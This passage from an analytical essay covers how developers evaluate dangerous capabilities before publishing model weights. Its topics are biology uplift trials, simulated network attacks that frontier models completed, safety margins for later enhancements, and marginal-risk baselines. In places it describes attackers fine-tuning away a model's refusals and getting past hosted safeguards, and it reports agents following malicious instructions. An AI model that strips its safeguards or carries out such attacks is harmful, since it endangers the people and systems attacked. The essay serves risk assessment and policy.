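or from 8.8 points worse to 6.1 points better. A doubling of the internet group's rate would be a gain of 6.6 points, so this interval only just excludes one. But the formula is unreliable with so few successes. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives a range of 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. Hong and colleagues' own interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial does not safely exclude the possibility that models doubled the beginners' chance of success.

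Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

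The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success was just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The same statistical model estimates that access makes completing the actual three-task sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be wrong to cube the single-task figure and conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of completing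 all three tasks.

Even so, the result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That seems reasonable for mid-2025 models and for beginners working alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

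The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Righetti's hypothetical "gold standard" would give each participant $50,000 and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including buying the equipment and getting past suppliers' customer checks. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left those steps out.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

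One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to an apprenticeship, where just moving a small amount of liquid between containers can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. The trial gives this explanation some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

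*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, and a model should have been able to help with these choices.

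According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of them also used a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

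If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had still succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But it suggests that part of the barrier was bad advice, which a better model could remove even if people's practical skills stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift.

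Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than it sounds. Someone who replied to Righetti's essay had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, and pointed out that many people have worked in a laboratory for a month. An attacker could recruit one of them, or pay one to teach a beginner under the pretence of running a training course.

### When a trial takes longer than a launch

Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards. He says this plan does not work for releases that nobody can roll back.

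A developer planning to publish weights has fewer choices. If the model passes every written test, no quick, inexpensive test will show whether it is dangerous. The developer has to wait for a trial, keep the model on its own servers in the meantime, or publish without knowing.

Developers may not always need to wait for a trial with that exact model. If an earlier trial found no uplift from a clearly stronger model, that is some evidence that the new one provides none either. But this holds only if the earlier trial was large enough to detect a worrying effect and an attacker couldn't train the new model to surpass the old one. A trial with a two-in-three chance of missing a doubling is weak support for a permanent decision.

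### An attack with nobody defending

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out the whole operation, so the results don't depend on how well a beginner follows advice. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps in nine stages, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates the whole attack would take people about 20 hours.

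AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the full attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A developer that recorded only complete attacks would have scored Opus 4.6 at zero and missed that models were already getting halfway.

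In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. But the newer one also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before, so it was probably better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says people disagreed about how good the model was partly because they had tested different versions of it. A developer about to publish weights therefore needs results for the exact file it will publish.

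These results are better evidence of real harm than a quiz score, but AISI had removed several obstacles. The model started with access to the network. Nobody was watching for intruders, the network had no defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

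Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of an attack this long. If each of the 32 steps carried a 3% chance that someone would notice and stop the attack, about 38% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. With a 10% chance at each step, only about 3% would. The newer version's 60% success rate would then fall to about 23% in the first case and 2% in the second. The 3% and 10% chances are invented, and the simulation can't show which is closer to reality. A skilled attacker might also avoid the steps most likely to be noticed.

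In July, AISI said its simulated networks still had no active defenders, and the later Zero Energy network had no human security team either. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended network and checked how far they got using the network's traffic records and security logs. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and adding some changed the ranking. So an undefended simulation may overstate the danger to a bank with its own security team, while a test with poor tools understates it. Attackers can also look for companies that, like AISI's simulation, have weak defences and nobody watching.

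### How Anthropic combined the evidence

In 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, used separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons and for help with novel ones. Based on mixed evidence, Anthropic treats the first threshold as reached but not the second.

The first judgement is stricter than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This is a sensible response to the asymmetry. Once the tests that used to show a model was safe can no longer do so, a developer that waits for proof of danger may wait too long, especially if the available trial could easily miss a real effect.

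For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran trials in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans with or without AI. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. In June, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

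Both statements could be true. A score of 0.64 is not a 64% chance of success, because the missing part of a plan may be the one that everything else depends on. A novel weapon also requires original research, which adds a difficult step. But the evidence for the second judgement seems weaker, since it relies heavily on written plans. Righetti expects laboratory trials with expert teams to be much harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

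Anthropic hosts these models, so it can still correct a misjudgement. A developer that published weights on the same evidence could not.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think the tests encourage too much alarm. Olvera argues that AI makes much less difference if the hard part of an attack is physical work rather than finding information. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that getting a live virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the most dramatic warnings rest on limited evidence, partly because nobody has yet carried out such an attack with AI.

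Others think the same tests are too weak to be reassuring. Righetti notes that participants in a trial may be slow to learn how to use a model, and that it can take months for others to build tools that make it more useful. In the Transformer article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting a complete answer, and trying to find the pieces yourself. That difference would make models useful to an attacker even when all the information is already online.

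The critics disagree partly because they want proof of different things. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can justify costly measures. They contrast this with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A model that passes the written tests but has never been through a trial would be released under the first rule but not the second.

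The first rule is much harder to defend for published weights than for a hosted model, because proof of danger could come when it is too late to act. But a developer that has to prove safety needs to know how much uplift is acceptable, or no trial could meet that requirement. Righetti doesn't claim to know the acceptable level even for his ideal trial. He asks whether it would be alarming enough if 5% of participants succeeded, or whether it would take 50%. In the summer of 2025, about 6% of the beginners completed the core tasks, and most of those who did had no AI model to help them.

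## Allowing for improvements made after release

The Active Site trial gave beginners the models and tools of summer 2025, so its results show what beginners could do at that time. A benchmark score likewise measures how a model did on one day with the prompts and software the testers had. Published weights stay in circulation for years, so before releasing them a developer has to estimate the most that anyone will manage to do with them over that time.

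Meta, for example, published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released a set of 1,000 worked examples for teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Anyone with the weights could then train the model on those examples at very little cost, and no test in July 2024 could have included that training.

### What improves without the developer

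Several things can make an unchanged set of weights more useful to an attacker:

- Tools and surrounding software: people connect the model to a browser or a code interpreter, or write a program around it (a scaffold) that splits a task into steps, keeps notes and sends failed attempts back for another try.
- Further training: better training data and cheaper methods appear, and people share altered copies.
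- More computing per answer: the model can reason for longer, or produce a hundred answers and submit the best one.
- Other models: a newer model can write the scaffold, check the answers or supply training examples.
- Cheaper hardware: this does not raise the most the model can do, but more people can afford to reach it, and each of them can make more attempts.

Help from newer models is easy to overlook because it is often unavailable on the day of the test. For example, one technique trains a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one. This can't improve the best model in the world at release because there is no better model to teach it, but a year later there probably will be. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that stronger models can also help a weaker one by writing scaffolds for it, without changing its weights. On questions about what other people believe, these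 scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini far more than the ones it wrote for itself.

Cheaper hardware probably matters more for hacking than for biology. A set of written instructions already costs very little to generate, while a hacking campaign may need thousands of long runs. The number of capable users may also grow because large budgets buy less of an advantage. MIT IDE (2026) summarises an argument by the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson that extra computing will bring diminishing returns, so models trained and run with modest resources will come close to the best ones.

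### Measuring gains in training compute

The first systematic estimate of these gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they converted both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with an improvement, and a model without the improvement would need C′ to reach the same score, then

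compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement did as much for the score as training with five times the computing. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and usually looked for a small improved model that beat a larger plain one, which gives only a lower limit. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and several were above 20. These are some of their examples:

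| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 (facts, arithmetic and dates) | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13 (answering questions) | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | Over 9 (many benchmarks) | None | 10 times |
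| Generating 100 solutions and letting a trained checker choose | Over 26 (mathematics) | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that explores and revises several solutions | Over 10 (coding) | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 (a range of tasks) | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues cite $50 million for GPT-4's training, and 0.1% of that is $50,000, not counting labour. In one case, further training of a checker took about 0.001% as much computing as the original training, but people first had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning as right or wrong. At five seconds a label, this is over 1,100 hours of work, and experts might have to do it if the subject is dangerous.

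The individual figures are rough. Researchers often publish the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. A figure can also be high because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark, which makes any other improvement look enormous by comparison. The estimate for step-by-step prompting is probably too high because the large model in the comparison had too little training for its size. Many agents can also do things that no plain model can, such as running code, so no amount of training compute is equivalent. Davidson and colleagues trust the overall pattern more than any one number, which seems right.

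Later measurements broadly agree with this pattern. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from training models to reason at length before answering. It fitted a curve relating training compute to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match its reasoning successor, o1, on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the gain was equivalent to around 10 times the compute, ranging from 1 to 100 times. Comparing two Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain to the reasoning training and half to the longer answers. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

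These estimates depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from, but they suggest that a fivefold allowance may be too small. If a developer had published a model in mid-2024 with that allowance, this technique alone could have used it up.

Gains also differ from model to model. In a small exploratory test, *Humains-Junior* (2025) gave the same structured prompt to several models and measured their factual accuracy on 100 questions. GPT-4o improved by 11.8 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 0.3 points worse. With so few questions, each score has a sampling error of up to about 9 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But a tester who tried only this prompt on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have wrongly concluded that better prompting could not improve its performance.

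### Calculating the margin

A developer can now state the test that published weights have to pass:

measured capability + expected later gain + measurement error < capability threshold

The safety margin is the sum of the second and third terms. Measurement error covers abilities that a skilled attacker could already have drawn out of the model on the day of the test but the testers did not. Later gain covers improvements from methods that nobody has yet. To avoid counting the same improvement twice, testers should apply the best existing tools and training before they measure, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

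The developer can express the terms in any unit that suits all of them, such as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. An algorithm that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. Gains in this unit multiply, or add if the developer works in logarithms.

Suppose a model has one eighth of the effective compute at which models become dangerous. A fivefold gain brings it to five eighths of that threshold. If a second fivefold gain combines fully with the first, the model reaches about three times the threshold.

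The developer also has to allow for error in its tests. If they might have understated the model's capability by a factor of two, a single fivefold gain could take it to 10/8 of the threshold. With one such gain, the developer can tolerate an error of no more than a factor of 1.6.

Relying on the expected gain is slightly risky, because an average can hide the cases that matter. If the later gain is equally likely to be a factor of 2 or 12.5, the model has a 50% chance of ending up at about 1.6 times the threshold, even though the average gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5, would leave it below the threshold. A developer that can correct a mistake could plan for the middle of the range, but one that is publishing weights should plan for somewhere near the top.

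A gain on one subject also doesn't automatically carry over to another. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in compute would, but it won't help a beginner whose cells keep dying. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Eli and Joel argue that any assessment of open or stolen weights should count later improvements. They also want researchers to measure the gains directly on tests related to dangerous capabilities. This would be better than converting everything to compute, provided the test is hard enough to leave room for improvement.

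### Why gains usually combine only in part

Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people apply several improvements to the same task, though they did not have enough data to check. If every gain multiplied, a handful of fivefold improvements would produce a gain of thousands of times, and old models would keep overtaking new ones.

Part of the reason is that different methods fix some of the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong. Taking the most common of many answers fixes 20 of them, and using a trained checker to pick the answer also fixes 20. If 15 of these questions are the same, the two methods together fix 25. The remaining 15 mistakes may all have one cause that neither method addresses, such as a fact the model never learned. In that case, a third way of choosing among the model's answers won't fix them either.

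The developers of AlphaCode, a system for writing programs, for example, added six improvements one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two of the six account for the whole rise. The last one, a cleverer way of choosing which solutions to submit, lowered the score very slightly. In another case, further training on scientific text gave about a 5-fold gain on a set of school mathematics problems, and adding majority voting raised the gain only to 6-fold.

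On a harder set of mathematics problems, though, the figures for the same pair were 1,700 for the training alone and 1.2 million for both. Davidson and colleagues find some of these figures implausible and attribute them to their method of extrapolation. Some improvements may really complement each other, since a model that plans well can make better use of a browser. *AI4AI at Test-Time* also found that scaffolds by different builders fixed partly different errors, so combining them might work better than using any one alone.

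In the worked example, even with no measurement error, the model stays below the threshold only if the second gain shrinks from 5 to less than 1.6. Diminishing returns might well be that strong, but a developer shouldn't assume so. The developer can test combinations of existing techniques itself, so it only has to guess at the effects of unknown ones.

### Fixed buffers

The simplest way to choose a margin is to fix it in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and further training. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the 2024 revision weakened the policy by extending the three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month interval and counted it in calendar time because the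 company had no metric for the value of these improvements.

The fourfold figure was the distance between tests, so the buffer below the threshold had to be larger. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* tentatively read the buffer as at least sixfold. If it was sixfold, a model just under the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and reach two thirds of the threshold. That leaves a factor of only 1.5 to cover both new techniques and measurement error. This margin might be enough for a company that tests again within months and can then add safeguards, but it would be far too small for weights that nobody can recall after release.

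Anthropic also built caution into the scoring. According to Davidson and colleagues, in 2023 it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. This method is easy to apply, but nobody can say how much improvement after release it allows for.

A buffer can compensate for poor testing for a while. An Anthropic employee replying to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* admitted "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That is a good use of a buffer, but it stops working as models get closer to the threshold. By then, the developer needs a much better estimate of the error in its tests.

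Under version 2.2, the test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Excluding surprising advances is reasonable for a hosted model, because the next round of tests can detect their effects. But when a model's weights are published, a large part of the margin's purpose is to allow for such advances.

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and relies instead on arguments in published Risk Reports. These reports are due every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Other rules mention a safety margin without fixing its size. A framework text from METR (2025), based on the EU's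 Code of Practice, asks for "appropriate safety margins", and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 makes public downloads conditional on showing such a margin, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

### Extrapolating the trend

A developer could instead estimate how fast capabilities improve and project that rate forward. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 a year. At that rate, a model at one eighth of the threshold would cross it in about six months.

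That would be a poor forecast for an old set of weights, because MIRI compares newly trained models. These benefit from new designs and training data from the start, while someone holding a 2024 model can add only some of this afterwards, and nobody knows how much. Eli and Joel tried to estimate the trend in post-training gains alone and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

The choice of rate matters a lot over several years. The table shows how far below the threshold a model would have to start at each rate, before any allowance for error. The first two rates are invented.

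| Improvement per year | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times below | 8 times | 32 times |
| 5 times | 5 times below | 125 times | 3,125 times |
| 60 times (MIRI's estimate for new models) | 60 times below | 216,000 times | About 780 million times |

A constant rate of improvement is doubtful when a model's weights are fixed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some improvements, such as taking the most common of several answers, may be one-time gains. They expect tools, agents and training data to keep getting better, and they leave open whether the total gain has a limit.

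### Testing old models again

The third method replaces some of the guesswork with measurement. Testers keep the old model and repeat the danger tests on it whenever a promising tool or training method appears. Suppose the model that started at one eighth of the threshold reaches one third a year later. Its score has grown by a factor of about 2.7, so the original allowance of 5 was enough for that year. If the same rate continued, the model would cross the threshold in another 13 months.

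For a hosted model, this is a useful warning, because there is still time to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can also anticipate some improvements, because customers build them through its service. Davidson and colleagues accept that a developer that monitors use and blocks risky additions may need a smaller buffer.

If a developer gets the same result for a model it has already published, it can warn governments and tell software companies which kinds of flaw to look for, but it can't change the copies people already have.

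Retesting published models is still worthwhile because the results can inform the next release. If five old models each gained more in two years than their developers had allowed for, the developer of a sixth should widen its margin. Published weights are well suited to this because outside researchers can run the tests without asking permission.

### How many years to allow for

If a developer has to account for every improvement that anyone will ever make, it can probably never show that a capable model will stay below the threshold, so the rule would forbid nearly every release. Developers also have no reason to be careful in running a test that no model can pass.

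A developer might set a finite horizon, counting improvements only until attackers could get the same help from other models, since keeping these weights private would then prevent little further harm. This is sensible, but the weights could still do harm after that date, and the developer has to forecast when other models will offer the same help. It should also choose the horizon before seeing the test results. Otherwise it will be tempted to shorten the horizon from five years to two if the model fails when five years of improvements are counted.

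The other reply is that defences also improve. If companies repair the software flaws a model can find, attackers need a more capable model to do the same damage, so the threshold rises. Suppose improvements triple the model's effective compute each year, while better defences double the effective compute an attack requires. The ratio of the model's effective compute to the threshold then grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Over three years it grows by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 27 if defences didn't change, so a model that starts at one eighth of the threshold is still below it after three years.

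How much a developer can count on defenses improving depends on the danger. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For hacking, it said that defensive uses of AI might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. A developer might therefore look two years ahead for hacking and five for biology. If a model's abilities were at one eighth of each threshold at release and doubled every year, they would reach half the hacking threshold after two years, so the model would pass that test with room for a twofold error. After five years they would reach four times the biology threshold, so it would fail that one.

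## Comparing a model with what is already available

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to forecast when attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Some of that help may already be available on the day of release. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. This depends on what people can already download, so a very capable model can add less risk than a mediocre one that was the first of its kind to be released.

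### Two threats in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. It adapts threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table shows the method's six steps and how the paper applied them in early 2024 to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
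|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools, some of them free | People have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
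| Added risk | Low: no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Considerable: open models can learn to depict a particular person, and non-experts can use them |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard: many of the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can act against specially adapted versions |
| Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep the better tools and that improving models don't tip the balance towards attackers | Assumes that nobody can fix the models already released |

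The developer can't recall the weights in either case, yet the two estimates of added risk are very different. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same facts are on Wikipedia. Such a study could be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that the model increased it.

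The low estimate for software flaws is now out of date, since models have become much better at hacking since 2024. The method has remained more useful than the estimate, but evaluators have been slow to adopt it. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and models. The method is also not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

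### A high rank and easy access

A leaderboard shows which model scores highest. To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs to know who will be able to do something they couldn't do before the model's release. The highest-scoring model may add less risk than one that scores well below it.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on both safe and risky cybersecurity tasks. At one of its thresholds for what counts as risky, the three open-weight models completed 59.3% to 63.6% of the risky tasks. Among the seven closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6%, and the other five completed none. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those five, though it did very well on the safe tasks it agreed to attempt.

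The scores of zero mostly reflect the companies' controls. Providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' recorded refusals. If a company published one of these models, the filters would remain on its servers, so the company could learn almost nothing about the release from the score of zero.

Price also affects who gains access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the prices of open and closed models. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The two would tie on a leaderboard of those tasks, but an attacker could afford about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model can therefore add risk even if it isn't the first to offer a capability.

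### One model and several baselines

In an invented example, a developer trains its new model to be as dangerous as possible and finds that someone with moderate skills has a 40% chance of completing a particular attack using it. The marginal risk depends on what that person would have used without the model.

| What the attacker has without the new model | Chance of success | Difference the new model makes |
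|---|---|---|
| Only the internet | 10% | 30 points higher |
| The best open-weight model, as published | 25% | 15 points higher |
| The same open-weight model after malicious fine-tuning | 38% | 2 points higher |
| The best hosted model, with its safeguards working | 12% | 28 points higher |
| The same hosted model after the attacker has fine-tuned its refusals away | 60% | 20 points lower |

The new model quadruples the attacker's chance of success compared with the internet, but hardly changes it compared with a fine-tuned copy of the model's open-weight predecessor. The second baseline is more realistic here, because someone who can fine-tune the new model can probably fine-tune the old one too. Comparing a fine-tuned new model with an unmodified old one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, makes the new one look more dangerous than it is.

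The internet is still a useful baseline for measuring how much language models as a whole have helped attackers, which in this case is 30 points. The 2-point figure does not show that the new model is harmless.

When the baseline is a hosted model, it depends on how many attackers can get past the model's safeguards. Suppose there is no comparable open-weight model, and attackers who can't get past them have only the internet. If 5% of attackers can get past the safeguards, publishing the new model raises the average chance of success by 28.5 percentage points (95% of the 30-point gain over the internet alone). If half can, the increase is only 15 points. Weak safeguards on hosted models therefore make an open release look safer, but only because the existing situation is worse. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues want assessors to examine hosted safeguards instead of assuming that they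 work.

Small differences are also hard to measure. If testers run 300 independent trials with each model, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.8 points at 95% confidence. The new model could be almost 10 points more dangerous than the old one, or somewhat less dangerous. Testers would need about 9,300 trials with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. A developer's report of "no significant difference" after 300 trials may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the difference is negligible.

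### Ten small increases

Suppose this release is the first of ten, perhaps by different companies, and each model raises the attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before. After ten releases, that chance has risen from 38% to 58%. Each comparison, with 300 trials, would be unlikely to show a significant increase, so each company could truthfully say that it found no clear difference from what was already available.

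Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of reasoning "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They accept comparisons with other models as one source of information, but think an open-weight release should not depend on how the model compares with the previous one. An open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently because its developer cannot withdraw it like a hosted model, so each release makes the next one easier to justify.

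One remedy is a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is a 50% chance of success, the first six models can pass and the seventh, at 52%, can't. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the ceiling. With 300 trials per model, this would stop the series after the third model, at 44%, because the fourth could plausibly be above 50%. For open weights, they also suggest setting the ceiling well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway.

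People will disagree about where to set the ceiling on total risk, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must choose one before they use marginal risk at all. Otherwise, they could end up accepting a dangerous technology through a series of small increases in risk.

Another remedy is to freeze the baseline at a date. The developer might compare every new model with the best open-weight model of January 2026 and allow an increase of no more than 10 points. With a starting level of 38%, the fifth model would pass at 48% and the sixth would fail. This resembles a ceiling, except that its height depends on what was available on that date. If models were already too dangerous by then, freezing the baseline makes that level permanently acceptable. Testers also have to decide whether to give the old model new tools, which would raise its score and so move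 the baseline.

Both remedies work less well when another company ignores them. If a rival publishes a model that gives attackers a 60% chance, a ceiling of 50% prevents less harm and still denies users the benefits of any model above it. A developer could reasonably ask for an exception for models no more dangerous than the rival's. But tests with 300 trials can't distinguish 60% from 62%, so the level of danger could still climb under this exception. The exception should therefore require the new model to be clearly less dangerous than the rival's, even though this would also block some releases that would have added no danger.

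A ceiling doesn't have to stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. That would be a good reason to raise the ceiling, and a much stronger one than another company having crossed it.

### Judging what a model can do, whoever is ahead

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for absolute measures. It assesses models from seven Chinese developers and objects to the usual practice of judging them by how far they trail American ones. If a Chinese model can run a hacking campaign by itself, it threatens Americans even if an American model can do it better. CNAS thinks policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

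This is persuasive for a government preparing its defences. The government can't stop the release, so it mainly needs to know which attacks have become possible. A developer deciding whether to publish also needs to know whether keeping the model private would prevent any of those attacks.

CNAS doesn't always follow its own advice. It says agents based on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. Without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether this means 12% against 1%, or 0.12% against 0.01%. CNAS also attributes the most serious risks to the Chinese Communist Party's control over developers. That may be right for censorship and espionage, but criminals could use a capable hacking model from any country, so the case for absolute measures applies equally to American open-weight models.

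### How long a hosted capability stays contained

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites earlier research that estimated open-weight models lag the best hosted models by 6 to 12 months in general capabilities. AISI measured the lag in hacking and found that it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had fallen to 4 to 7 months by July 2026.

AISI mainly studied GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested it and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

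| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

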